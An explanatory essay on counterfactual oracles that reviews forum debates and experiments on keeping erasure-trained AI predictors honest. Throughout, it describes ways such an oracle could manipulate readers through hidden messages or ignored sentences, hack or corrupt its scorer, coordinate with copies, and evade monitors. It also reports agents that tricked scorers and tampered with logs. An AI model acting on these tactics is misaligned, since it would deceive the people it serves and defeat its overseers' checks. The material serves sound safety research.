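Being able to recognize test questions doesn't help predict a properly random draw. Test questions look different from ordinary ones because somebody wrote them for a test, but the device picks erased episodes from the questions that Alice was going to ask anyway. If the draw came after the question, any detector that saw only the question would have an AUROC of 0.5, however capable it was.

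The measurements matter more when designers take shortcuts, such as erasing only answers to specially written questions. Suppose the oracle recognises 80% of erased questions and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, close to the best result in *EvalDetectBench*. With a 1% erasure rate, an unflagged question then has a 0.25% chance of erasure. An honest forecast is still best, but a one-point error lowers the expected reward by only a quarter as much as it would if the oracle had no cue. The oracle would mistake about 100 out of 500 erased episodes for ordinary ones, so training would still correct its behaviour there, but with a perfect cue there would be no such episodes to train on.

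Training can also introduce cues after the draw. The company's profit arrives a year later, and the designers may then rerun the network on the stored question to work out how to adjust its weights. The network could behave differently in this second run if anything reveals that the run is part of training. One possible cue is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training but not in use. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found that models can notice this kind of interference. Designers can avoid the problem by leaving dropout off and keeping the second run otherwise identical to the first.

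### When an erased answer gets out

The derivation also assumed that an erased answer has no effect on the outcome. But a technician might open the sealed memory, or Alice might notice that the oracle took an hour instead of its usual minute and guess that the news is bad. The oracle would then earn reward in some episodes where its answer influenced people, which the erasure was meant to prevent.

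How much this matters depends on how often it happens and on the scoring rule. Suppose that erased forecasts for the company reach investors with probability $\lambda$, and that they react as they would to a published forecast. Under squared error, the expected score after an erasure is

$$-(1-\lambda)(6-p)^2-\lambda\,(4.2-0.4p)^2.$$

The best forecasts are as follows.

| Chance that an erased answer leaks | Best forecast, squared error | Best forecast, product score |
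|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 6.05 |
| 10% | 6.08 | 6.61 |
| 50% | 6.62 | 12.75 |

A rare leak hardly changes the forecast, because moving it away from 6 would make the oracle less accurate whenever its answer doesn't leak. But suppose the oracle may add a sentence of explanation and the scorer grades only the number. The oracle can then choose any wording without reducing its accuracy. If a forecast of 6 leaks, the company earns 7.8 and the oracle loses 3.24. A sentence that persuaded investors to ignore the forecast would prevent that loss. Even if only one erased answer in a million leaked, the oracle would gain slightly by including the sentence, and Alice would read it in the 99% of episodes in which the answer isn't erased. The sentence might be harmless, but the oracle would have chosen it for its effect on readers. Restricting the oracle to numbers prevents this,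 but it also removes any explanation Alice might have wanted.

In a comment on Armstrong's *JFK* post, V_V suggested that a smart oracle would suspect a back channel, for example that users could somehow read its mind. It might also care about cases where its message influenced the world without being "read" as the designers defined it. Armstrong answered that the design relies on the reward, not on a false belief about readers.

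The commenter gjm thought this didn't settle the matter. If the reward makes an oracle behave exactly as if it believed noise had destroyed its message, it should also act on what that belief implies. After seeing evidence that people know the message, the oracle would conclude that some unknown process had recovered it, and would then have a reason to influence those people.

Armstrong replies that the possibility of a leak affects the oracle differently before and after it answers. Suppose the chance of erasure is 1% and one erased message in a million leaks. While the oracle composes its answer, leaks make up only a millionth of the cases in which it can earn a reward, so it mostly ignores them. If it later sees Alice acting on the message, the device almost certainly released the message, and the chance that it was erased and then leaked is about one in a hundred million. But the oracle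 can now earn a reward only if the message leaked, so it will act as if that happened and try to influence what Alice does.

Armstrong accepted that the oracle would behave this way, but pointed out that its operators turn it off before it sees any such evidence. He and gjm then agreed that they no longer disagreed. His reply is convincing for an oracle that gives one complete answer and stops. It would not apply to a chat system in which Alice reads the beginning of an answer and asks a follow-up question before the episode ends, since her question would reveal that she had read it. Operators can also reset an oracle between questions, whereas Armstrong considers an autonomous AI that keeps running "more tricky".

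### The last reader

After an erasure, only the scorer still processes the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume in their safety result that this system "is not vulnerable to manipulation". If it is vulnerable, the oracle can get a high score by corrupting the scorer or the data it uses, as well as by forecasting accurately.

In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical machine calculates the score, and the oracle's output can affect that machine. Nothing guarantees that the machine will record correctness as its designers intended. If the solution is to make the scorer very hard to hack, Turner argued, the designers face the same problem as those who try to contain an AI in a box, because they are still running a system that searches for ways to defeat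 them. On this view, the counterfactual design replaces the problem of protecting Alice from manipulation with that of building a scorer that a superintelligence cannot manipulate.

Wei Dai replied that the replacement makes the problem much smaller, because the oracle has little to attack in a stored answer and a simple distance measure. He asked whether Turner really thought this was as risky as letting people see the output before they produced the training data.

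If the scorer accepts any text and tries to extract a number, an oracle that understood the software might send text that makes the extraction fail. A careless program might then record the missing score as 0, which is a perfect result under squared error. If the scorer accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 25, its designers can test all 26 possible inputs, and an attack through the content of the answer becomes very hard to imagine. This supports Wei Dai for short numerical answers, but Turner's objection is stronger for long texts that need a complicated program to judge them. Limiting the answer also doesn't stop an oracle that can affect the hardware by some other route while it computes.

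### True error and recorded error

Christiano joined the discussion with a point about training. He argued that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network, would not favour hacking the scorer. For a network with adjustable weights $\theta$ that outputs a forecast $p_\theta$, the method uses the slope of the squared error:

$$\nabla_\theta\,(X-p_\theta)^2=-2\,(X-p_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta.$$

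The profit $X$ enters this formula as a fixed number. The update moves the forecast towards $X$, and no term in it rewards the network for having changed $X$ or broken the scorer. Methods that reinforce any answer with a high recorded reward lack this protection. If a system trained this way happened to crash the scorer and got a perfect score, training would make it more likely to crash it again.

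The formula describes what training favours, but training might still produce a network with a different aim. Christiano therefore thought Turner's concern was an inner alignment problem. He also accepted that if an oracle reached zero error by hacking, it would stop receiving updates, so training would not correct it.

Wei Dai then pointed out that a trained oracle might aim to minimise either the actual distance between its answer and the true value or the error that the scorer records. Both aims lead to the same behaviour in every training episode where tampering is impossible, so designers can't tell them apart from the scores and might have to examine how the network works inside.

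He soon noticed that even the aim of minimising the true error isn't safe. An oracle with this aim could leave the scorer alone and change the outcome to match its forecast, if it found a way.

| What the oracle tries to minimise | With no way to interfere | With a way to interfere |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded error | Forecasts 6 | Makes the scorer record zero |
| The true error | Forecasts 6 | Makes the profit match its forecast |
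| The true error, treating the profit as beyond its influence | Forecasts 6 | Forecasts 6 |

Only the aim in the bottom row is safe. Wei Dai called an agent with that aim "rather unnatural", because it would have to ignore an influence it had, and he wondered whether training could reliably produce one. He later noted in his post that he had changed his mind about its original claim that a secure scorer makes reward hacking impossible.

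His worry is strongest for a system that already plans how to affect the world, since such a system would have to leave one useful option out of its plans. It is weaker for a network that has learned to map questions to forecasts without considering the effects of its answers. That network would ignore its influence by default, and the formula above gives it no incentive to do otherwise.

There is evidence that AI agents tamper with scoring when they have the opportunity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents under test had worked together to trick their scorer into accepting cheats and had tried to tamper with logs. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions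 to complete them or appear to. These agents could run programs and take many steps, so their behaviour is stronger evidence that capable systems will pursue a recorded score than that an oracle limited to one number could corrupt that score.

The oracle can also give harmful answers if someone else corrupts the scorer. Wei Dai's post gives the examples of an unfriendly government or a hostile AI gaining control of the training data. Suppose intruders make the scorer record a profit of 25 whenever the device erases a forecast for the company. The oracle does best by predicting what the scorer will record. If it foresees the intrusion, it announces 25 in every episode, including those Alice reads, because it cannot tell which answers the device will erase. The intruders can therefore determine every answer by controlling the score in only 1% of episodes. If the scorer takes the profit from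 several independent sources and stops when they disagree, the intruders have to corrupt every source.

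## Repeated questions, copies and several oracles

An oracle that can neither foresee the random draw nor corrupt the scorer can still have a reason to manipulate its readers if it cares about more than one episode. An answer that Alice reads earns zero reward, so her reaction doesn't affect the oracle's reward in that episode. But her reaction can change which questions she asks next, or whether she keeps the oracle running. An oracle that also counts later rewards can influence these decisions through the 99 answers in 100 that she reads.

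The oracle may have to give up little reward to do so. In the earlier example of a company that earns 4 or 8 with equal probability, an honest forecast of 6 has an expected reward of −0.04 per episode under squared error. Suppose a forecast of 3 would alarm Alice so much that from then on she would only ask the oracle about companies with perfectly predictable profits, for which its expected reward would be 0. On average, forecasting 3 lowers the reward by a further 0.09 in the current episode and raises it by about 0.04 in every later one, so the oracle recovers the loss within three further episodes. If it could alarm Alice with a sentence that the scorer ignores, it would lose no reward in the current episode, and even the slightest concern for later episodes would favour the manipulation.

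### Defining a short-sighted reward and getting a short-sighted model

An oracle like this gives up its reward now to help later versions of itself. To prevent this, Armstrong proposed under *Oracle paper* that the reward be defined separately for each episode.

Such a reward doesn't guarantee a network that pursues only that reward, because training adjusts the network's weights according to its scores and doesn't set its goal directly. A network that minimises its error in the current episode and one that minimises its total error over many episodes will get the same scores as long as neither can influence later episodes. Researchers call an oracle myopic if it optimises only for the current episode's reward.

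The learning method matters too. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the commenter Ofer imagined a learner that keeps its network unchanged after a success and replaces all the weights with random ones after a failure. Each update depends only on the current episode. But if some network would succeed in every later episode, the learner should end up with such a network if it runs for long enough. A network could keep succeeding by making later episodes easy.

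Suppose an honest network succeeds in 90% of episodes, so it lasts 10 episodes on average. A manipulative network has only an 80% chance of succeeding in its first episode, but if it survives, its influence on readers raises its success rate to 99.9% in every later episode. It lasts 801 episodes on average. Even if only 1% of the random replacements are manipulative and the rest are honest, a manipulative network will be running in about 45% of all episodes.

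Christiano replied that he wouldn't call this learner episodic, because it optimises total performance and ignores the boundaries between episodes. He used "episodic" for methods that improve performance within an episode while treating the episode's starting conditions as fixed, as most common methods do. Wei Dai had needed to simulate Ofer's learner in his head to see the problem, so he asked for a quicker test. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether a method makes models with a particular property more likely to emerge. Ofer's learner clearly favours models that raise rewards in later episodes, since any model that lasts a long time must do this.

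Gradient descent works differently. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $s_t$ the state of the world when episode $t$ begins, and $L(\theta,s_t)$ the loss in that episode, which training tries to reduce. The update uses

$$\frac{\partial L(\theta,s_t)}{\partial\theta},$$

with $s_t$ held fixed. Today's answer could also change tomorrow's loss by changing the world, but this effect is a separate term,

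$$\frac{\partial L(\theta,s_{t+1})}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial\theta},$$

which the update leaves out. Wei Dai added that the update should lead away from weights that raise the current loss to reduce future losses. Ofer later agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent, but thought that it still applies to evolutionary algorithms.

This protects Alice only from manipulation that makes the forecast less accurate. Gradient descent would correct the forecast of 3, which increases the error in erased episodes, but not an alarming sentence that the scorer ignores.

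The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguished two causes of the problem. If the training method rewards success across episodes, the designers have set the wrong objective, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. If the method rewards only the current episode but training produces a far-sighted model anyway, inner alignment has failed. Hubinger found this second case quite plausible, because far-sighted agents may be simpler or easier for training to find. Wei Dai was less worried because he thought that how far ahead a model plans probably depends on adjustable weights, so gradient descent should keep reducing it until the model is fully myopic.

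Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, which makes a reward count less for each step of delay. The factor applies only within an episode, so training doesn't specify how the agent should value rewards after the episode ends. If the boundary between episodes is blurred, as it would be in the real world, an agent might naturally apply the same discount to rewards beyond it. Wei Dai pointed out that an oracle trained on single answers may have no steps to discount. Hubinger's argument seems more worrying for an oracle built from a model that has already learned to carry out long tasks.

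### Experiments on short-sighted training

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents small tests of whether a learning method stays myopic. In one, a model predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero. If its prediction for B is above 0.5, A has no randomness in the next round. The most accurate prediction is zero for both numbers. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but removes A's variance from the next round's error. A far-sighted model would therefore make this prediction whenever A's variance is large enough.

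Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Models trained this way often failed, even though the measure of performance was the same. The replacement step compares models after their predictions have had time to change the task, so it favours those that have made the task easier. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also sometimes failed their tests, so a common method does not guarantee myopia. The separation that Bengio and colleagues propose would rule out the kind of selection used in population-based training.

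Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the models through separate copies of the environment, so a model that made the task easier would not be there to benefit. This worked in the small tests but not in a simulated content recommender.

More recently, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested myopic training on language models at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that increase the sum of current and future rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises

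$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for valid, correct tests, even if they covered little of the task. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the task. Under MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same reward at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. The result held on average over ten runs of each method. In another experiment,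 ordinary training taught a model reviewing loan applications to hide forbidden information from a monitor and use it later, but MONA did not.

The third experiment used Camera Dropbox, a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the results that the original researchers released:

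| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating returned in this game when they lengthened the period over which the agent optimised its rewards. In the loan experiment, cheating returned even with myopic training when they based the approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the copy's result as the approval. The model being trained learned to pass hidden information to the copy. MONA therefore has to keep the consequences of an action out of its reward. But a counterfactual oracle can safely earn its reward from real outcomes, because an erased answer has no effect on them.

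Farquhar and colleagues prove with a causal influence diagram that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. They say that their method only removes an incentive created by training and does not guarantee how the trained model will behave. The experiments support the claim that myopic training usually produces models that act myopically on tasks like these, but a far-sighted model with no useful opportunity to cheat would have produced the same results.

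Heath also replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with one that had learned from examples which actions to approve. The best of these runs showed no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because the agent had barely learned to do the task.

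### Cooperation between copies

A perfectly myopic oracle may still have a reason to manipulate people if it takes other oracles into account. Fox's *Acausal Trade* describes how two agents could each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate or affect each other.

Suppose that Alice and Bob own identical oracles that forecast the profits of two different companies. Each company earns 4 or 8 with equal probability, and each owner's device independently erases 1% of answers. Suppose also that an oracle can hide a message in the decimals of its forecast that leads readers to hold the *other* company's profit at exactly 6. Hiding the message makes the oracle's own forecast wrong by 0.1, which gives it a squared-error penalty of 0.01.

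Alice's oracle can earn a reward only when her device erases its answer. In 99% of those episodes, Bob still reads the answer from his oracle. The expected scores for Alice's oracle after an erasure are:

| | Bob's oracle is honest | Bob's oracle hides the message |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's oracle is honest | −4.00 | −0.04 |
| Alice's oracle hides the message | −4.01 | −0.05 |

Whatever Bob's oracle does, Alice's oracle scores 0.01 more by being honest. A purely causal reasoner, which counts only the effects of its own answer, therefore gives the honest forecast. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both oracles would score higher if they cooperated but each scores higher individually by not cooperating, and Alice and Bob are safe because their oracles don't cooperate.

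An oracle could instead treat its choice as evidence of what the identical oracle will choose. It might also regard its choice as fixing the other's, since the same program produces the same output in an equivalent situation. It would then compare −4.00 with −0.05 and hide the message. The oracles don't even need to match perfectly. If $q$ is the probability that they make the same choice, hiding the message has the higher expected score when

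$$-0.05q-4.01(1-q)>-4q-0.04(1-q),$$

which is true whenever $q$ is above about 50.1%. A reward limited to one episode does not prevent this, because each oracle gains within the current episode from the message that the other one hid.

A commenter on *Oracle paper* described a similar problem involving past oracles. Suppose some message would persuade people to free every later oracle. An oracle that gives this message has some reason to think that earlier oracles gave it too, although its answer doesn't change what they did. It may therefore expect somebody to free it in the moments before its shutdown.

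Another comment, in Wei Dai's thread, considers an oracle that tries to bring about many runs of itself that are almost certain to get a perfect score. If it can't tell which run it is in, it may conclude that it is probably in one of these. It would do this only to improve its score in the current run. A reply points out that episodic training would still penalise this behaviour if it appeared during training, so this too is a question of inner alignment.

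All of these examples are speculative. A few decimals are unlikely to hold an instruction that anyone would follow, although a long text might. Gradient descent also does little to train an oracle to cooperate. After an erasure, it moves the forecast of Alice's oracle towards the recorded profit and does not reward the message intended for Bob's company. A method that selected whole groups of oracles by their combined score would reward such messages.

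Making Alice's oracle a causal reasoner may not be enough if Bob's is not one. Suppose that hiding the message in a forecast of 6 changes it to 6.1, and that Bob's oracle gets its readers to keep the profit of Alice's company at 6.1 instead of 6. The most accurate forecast for an erased episode is then about 6.1, so Alice's oracle announces the number that contains the message and unintentionally helps Bob's oracle by forecasting correctly.

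One possible remedy is for Alice's oracle to work out what everyone else would do if it were going to give a blank answer, then choose its best answer assuming they will still do that. Bob's oracle gains nothing from a blank answer by Alice's oracle, so it would have no reason to hide a message in return. The remedy fails if Bob's oracle sends the message anyway.

### Asking again after an erasure

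Several oracles can distort each other's forecasts without any cooperation. After an erasure, Alice has no forecast, so she may want to put the same question to a backup oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. Let $E_1$ be the erasure of the main oracle's answer and $E_2$ the erasure of the backup's. Alice wants to know what would happen if nobody read either answer, which is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid E_1,E_2].$$

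But if the main oracle predicts that Alice will ask the backup, its best answer is $\mathbb{E}[X\mid E_1]$, the expected value of $X$ in a world where she has probably read the backup's forecast.

Take the company that earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast and $4.2+0.6p$ if people read a forecast of $p$. The backup can earn a reward only if the device erases both answers, so it forecasts 6. Alice reads this forecast 99% of the time, and the company then earns 7.8. The main oracle's best forecast is therefore

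$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid E_1]=0.99\times7.8+0.01\times6=7.782.$$

In an ordinary episode the device doesn't erase the main oracle's answer, so Alice reads a forecast of about 7.8 without asking the backup. Her willingness to ask again has changed the forecast even though she didn't need to.

With two backups the forecast rises to about 8.86, and with three to 9.51. If Alice is prepared to keep asking until an answer gets through, every oracle is in the same position, and their shared forecast $p$ has to satisfy

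$$p=0.99\,(4.2+0.6p)+0.01p.$$

The solution is 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast, even though no oracle has tried to influence anyone. In the bank example, the corresponding equation has solutions at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the oracles might all predict a probable bank run because each expects the others to do so.

Alice can avoid this by waiting for the outcome before she asks again. A commenter under *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will also go unread, so that Alice could repeat her question. Armstrong replied that if the chance of one erasure is $\epsilon$, the chance of $n$ in a row is $\epsilon^n$, and that so many erasures would probably make Alice act very frustrated. Every answer would then describe a world with a frustrated Alice. At a 1% erasure rate, even three in a row would happen only once in a million attempts, leaving the designers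 almost no training examples. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer.

### Oracles with different owners

Alice can't stop Bob from asking his own oracle about the same company, even if she decides not to ask hers again. A commenter in Wei Dai's thread warned that counterfactual oracles with separate owners could learn from each other's published answers and end up making manipulative predictions.

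Suppose that investors read both forecasts, and that each device erases 1% of answers independently. When Alice's device erases her forecast, investors still see Bob's 99% of the time. If both oracles give the same forecast, it has to satisfy

$$p=0.99\,(4.2+0.6p)+0.01\times6,$$

which gives about 10.39, almost the self-fulfilling value. The oracles could reach it through ordinary learning. If both start at 6, Alice's oracle will usually see a profit of 7.8 after an erasure and raise its forecast. This raises the profits that Bob's oracle learns from, and so on. Each oracle ignores its own influence on the company but treats the other's as a fact about the world.

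The commenter's remark suggests that owners could fix this by all using the same random numbers in the same way. If one draw erases both forecasts, investors see neither and the company earns 6, so both oracles learn to forecast 6. A shared draw also removes the gain from cooperation in the earlier table. Whenever Alice's oracle can earn a reward, nobody reads the message hidden by Bob's oracle, so hiding messages only makes both oracles less accurate.

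The owners would have to agree on which questions belong together, since forecasts of the same profit might come out on different days. Competitors may also be reluctant to join. An owner who keeps publishing while the others are silent has the only forecast on the market, and that forecast restores the influence the shared draw was meant to remove. Even if everyone joined, an oracle that suspected others were outside the scheme could still have a reason to cooperate with them.

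### A hostile system in the predicted future

Even if an oracle's forecast is erased, other people and AI systems can still act before the scorer records the outcome it predicts. The hostile AI in Wei Dai's example of corrupted training data could therefore be created after the oracle answers.

Suppose Alice asks about a quantity that the scorer will measure in two days, and somebody will release a hostile AI tomorrow. If the device erases the oracle's answer, the AI could seize control of the quantity and set it to a value that works as a message, such as instructions that would lead people to build the AI sooner. Nobody reads the message in that episode, but an oracle that foresees this will also give the message when Alice does read its answer, as with intruders who control the scorer. Even a myopic, causal and perfectly honest oracle would pass on the message.

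The problem could also spread to earlier forecasts. If the message leads people to release the AI today, the AI could influence the outcome that another oracle forecast yesterday, and that oracle's answer could lead people to release the AI even earlier.

Several conditions have to hold. The hostile AI has to spend effort in a world where the oracle's answer was erased, to benefit a version of itself in a world where Alice read the answer. An AI that considers only the effects of its actions wouldn't do this. Different hostile AIs might also want to send different messages and interfere with each other. Finally, the oracle can hasten a hostile AI's arrival only if there is some chance that the AI will appear without the oracle's help, because otherwise the oracle has nothing to predict.

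The danger also depends on the kind of answer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI will set the company's profit to 25. The expected profit then rises only from 6 to 6.19, which still rounds to 6. The danger is greater when the oracle predicts a text. If it picks each text at random in proportion to its probability, it will give the hostile message about once in a hundred answers. Picking the single most likely text could be even worse. People might write any of thousands of harmless texts, each with a tiny probability, while the AI would always write the same one. The hostile message could then be the most likely text even though its probability is only 1%.

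Designers can reduce the risk by asking about the near future. If the chance that a hostile AI takes over is 1% a month, it is about 11% over a year but 0.03% over a day, and an AI would also find it harder to seize control of the outcome so quickly. Designers can also stop using other oracles after an erasure until the outcome is known, which prevents messages from passing backwards from one oracle to the next. Neither precaution suits a question about next year's profit, and both need the cooperation of other owners. If people rely on oracles to help them prevent hostile AI, silencing the oracles also makes the world where the message is erased, which is the world the forecasts describe, more dangerous than the real one.

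Wei Dai's post also raises the possibility that the oracle might believe it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change its training data at a particular moment. At that moment it would give whatever answer it expected the operators to reward, even if it was actually in the real world. Designers could not detect this from its earlier record, because its forecasts would have been accurate until then. They could try to make the oracle assign zero probability to simulated worlds, but they would need to control its beliefs directly. Telling an oracle trained on examples that it is in the real world would not be enough, since the operators of a simulation could tell it the same thing.

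## Getting useful answers once they will be read

Suppose the designers have dealt with all of these threats, and the counterfactual oracle honestly forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If Alice then reads the answer, its usefulness to her depends on how much readers change the outcome and on what people do when no answer arrives.

### Questions that suit an unread answer

Reading the Oracle's answer does not affect whether an earthquake happens or whether a theorem is true, so an answer that would be correct if nobody read it is also correct when someone does. This is also roughly true when the reader has little influence, such as a private investor who reads a forecast of national inflation and tells nobody.

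An unread-world forecast can also help when readers do change the outcome. Someone who asks how many homes a river will flood wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer, because that tells them whether to act. If they build a barrier in response, fewer homes may flood than the oracle forecast. However, Wei Dai points out that an oracle gets no reward for predicting a disaster that destroys it or its scorer, so its forecasts could give a false sense of security.

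The forecast is less helpful to someone who has to plan for what will really happen. A supplier who reads that the company will earn 6 and prepares for a company of that size will find that it earns 7.8.

A counterfactual oracle's forecast also depends on what people do after an erasure. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If staff give no extra care when a prediction is missing, the oracle announces 90%, the staff step in, and the chance falls to 20%. But if staff give extra care as a precaution whenever a prediction is missing, the oracle correctly announces 20%, the staff withhold extra care, and the chance rises to 90%. The designers therefore have to decide in advance what staff will do after an erasure, and whoever reads the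 forecast has to know that decision.

Sometimes people must also do extra work after an erasure to get a result they can score the answer against. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the device erases the answer.

### When a missing answer is news

People who depend on an oracle may behave oddly when they don't receive its message. Suppose investors have received a forecast every year for a decade, and its absence now alarms them so much that the company earns 3 instead of 6. The counterfactual oracle announces 3, which is the correct forecast if nobody reads it. If people react to a published forecast as before, the company then earns $4.2+0.6\times3=6$, so the forecast is wrong by 3 instead of 1.8. An army that relied on an oracle for warnings would have a worse problem, because every forecast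 would describe how the enemy behaves when the army has just lost its warning system.

This distortion grows as the oracle becomes more useful. Rarer erasures may make it worse, because people have less chance to get used to them. Designers could erase one forecast at a time so that a single gap doesn't alarm the whole market, but this conflicts with the shared draw that keeps several oracles from distorting each other's forecasts. Designers could also publish a simple statistical forecast after each erasure. The oracle would then describe a more ordinary world, though one where people had read the statistical forecast.

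### What the 2019 contest produced

In his 2019 forum post *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. Nobody had such an oracle, so the entries were untested designs, and Armstrong judged them himself. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* announced the winners in 2020. He thought the best suggestions for counterfactual oracles were those that would speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have achieved without the oracle's answer.

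Wei Dai won that category with several entries of this kind. One asks the oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over a future period. After an erasure, researchers keep writing, and the scorer later measures how similar the predicted posts are to the most popular real ones. In the other 99% of episodes, researchers can read months of their own future work at once. The work should be no better than what they would have written anyway, and no more dangerous unless a hostile AI would have written some of it. A similarity score does little to prevent mistakes, because a predicted proof with one wrong line looks almost identical to a correct one.

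In another entry, Alice sends a message back to herself. She commits to waiting a week after an erasure and then writing the message that would have been most useful to her a week earlier. The oracle predicts that message. If a supplier would go bankrupt on Thursday, Alice can read a warning on Monday. The message can cover anything she would learn in the week, so she doesn't have to think of the right question in advance. It is only reliable about events that reading it does not change. This method also carries the danger discussed earlier, that a hostile AI could pass instructions back through a chain of such messages. The contestant cousin_it won a prize for pointing this out.

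The contestant sandfort proposed delaying the message. The oracle chooses both a message and a time to deliver it, and nobody learns whether the device has erased the message until the episode ends. Until the message arrives, people therefore behave exactly as they would after an erasure, which avoids the alarm that a missing answer would cause. After an erasure, they record the time $t^*$ at which they wish the message had arrived. If the oracle chose the right message and the time $t$, its reward is

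$$-(t^*-t)^2.$$

The wrong message earns minus infinity, so if several messages are possible and the oracle has any doubt about which is right, every answer has that same expected reward. The scheme therefore works best with a single message, such as "stop". A research team could use the scheme to end a project before it became dangerous and keep the results obtained by then. But squared error penalizes early and late alerts equally. If the project is equally likely to become dangerous in month 8 or month 10, the oracle maximizes its expected reward by sending the alert in month 9, which is too late half the time.

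Evan Hubinger's entry puts the oracle inside a person's own reasoning. Let $M(Q)$ be the oracle's answer to the question $Q$, and let $H(Q\mid M)$ be the answer a person gives when they may ask the oracle about anything except $Q$ itself. After an erasure, the scorer charges the oracle the distance between the two:

$$d\big(H(Q\mid M),\,M(Q)\big).$$

At first the oracle is no help, so it learns to predict what a person would answer unaided. The person can then give the oracle parts of a problem and produce a better answer in the same time. The oracle learns to match that answer, and the process repeats. Researchers call this iterated amplification and distillation. Unlike predicting forum posts, it could take the oracle beyond what an unaided person can do.

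The drawback is that the person reads the oracle's answers to the smaller questions even when the main answer is erased. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might slant those answers to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Another participant described an extreme case in which every answer is a convincing argument for repeating that same argument, so that the person's answer matches the oracle's perfectly. Christiano replied that an oracle that optimizes only for its reward on the current question gains nothing by slanting an answer to help with another. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the oracle being myopic in this way.

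Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when the device also erases the answers to all the smaller questions. With two smaller questions and a 1% erasure rate, the device would erase all three answers once in a million attempts. The person would also have to do all the work alone. If each question leads to three smaller ones, ten levels deep, and each takes an hour, the whole tree would take 88,573 hours, or about 44 working years.

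Christiano also objected that people defended entries like these by analysing the oracle's incentives instead of asking which models training would produce.

### A ladder of oracles

In one of his entries, Wei Dai proposes asking the oracle the same question repeatedly. The oracle predicts how a political debate will go, a candidate uses the prediction to prepare, and the oracle predicts the debate again. This continues until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure occurs. Each prediction describes a world in which the candidate has studied the earlier predictions but not the latest one.

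Designers can turn this into a ladder of separate oracles. The first forecasts what will happen if people read nothing, the second what will happen if they read the first oracle's forecast, and so on. For the company, the ladder looks like this:

| Oracle | What people read in the world it forecasts | Its forecast | Profit if people read it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
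| Second | 6 | 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| Third | 7.8 | 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| Fourth | 8.88 | 9.53 | 9.92 | 0.39 |

The forecast of the $n$th oracle is

$$p_n=10.5-4.5\times0.6^{\,n-1},$$

so each step cuts the error by 40%. When Alice kept backup oracles to consult after an erasure, a similar drift towards 10.5 spoiled the forecast she wanted. Here the designers produce it on purpose and decide where to stop.

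Developers training three oracles could publish the third oracle's forecast 97% of the time, and the second's, the first's or nothing 1% of the time each. They would reward the first oracle only when people read nothing, the second only when people read the first's forecast, and the third only when people read the second's. No oracle is rewarded when people read its own forecast, so each has the same reason to be honest as an ordinary counterfactual oracle. Each oracle still needs its own supply of rare training episodes. The scheme also creates a new opportunity for the oracles to cooperate, because people read the second oracle's forecast in exactly the episodes where the third can be rewarded.

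A longer ladder can make the outcome worse. In the hospital that withholds extra care when a prediction is missing, the first oracle predicts a 90% chance of death. The second correctly predicts that the chance falls to 20% once staff have read the first forecast. If the hospital publishes the second forecast instead, staff withhold the extra care and the chance goes back to 90%. Further oracles keep alternating between 90% and 20%, and the patient is safer with the first oracle's inaccurate forecast than with the second's. Even when a ladder settles, the final forecast can depend on the first one, as with the repeated forecasts of a bank run.

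### A short list of permitted answers

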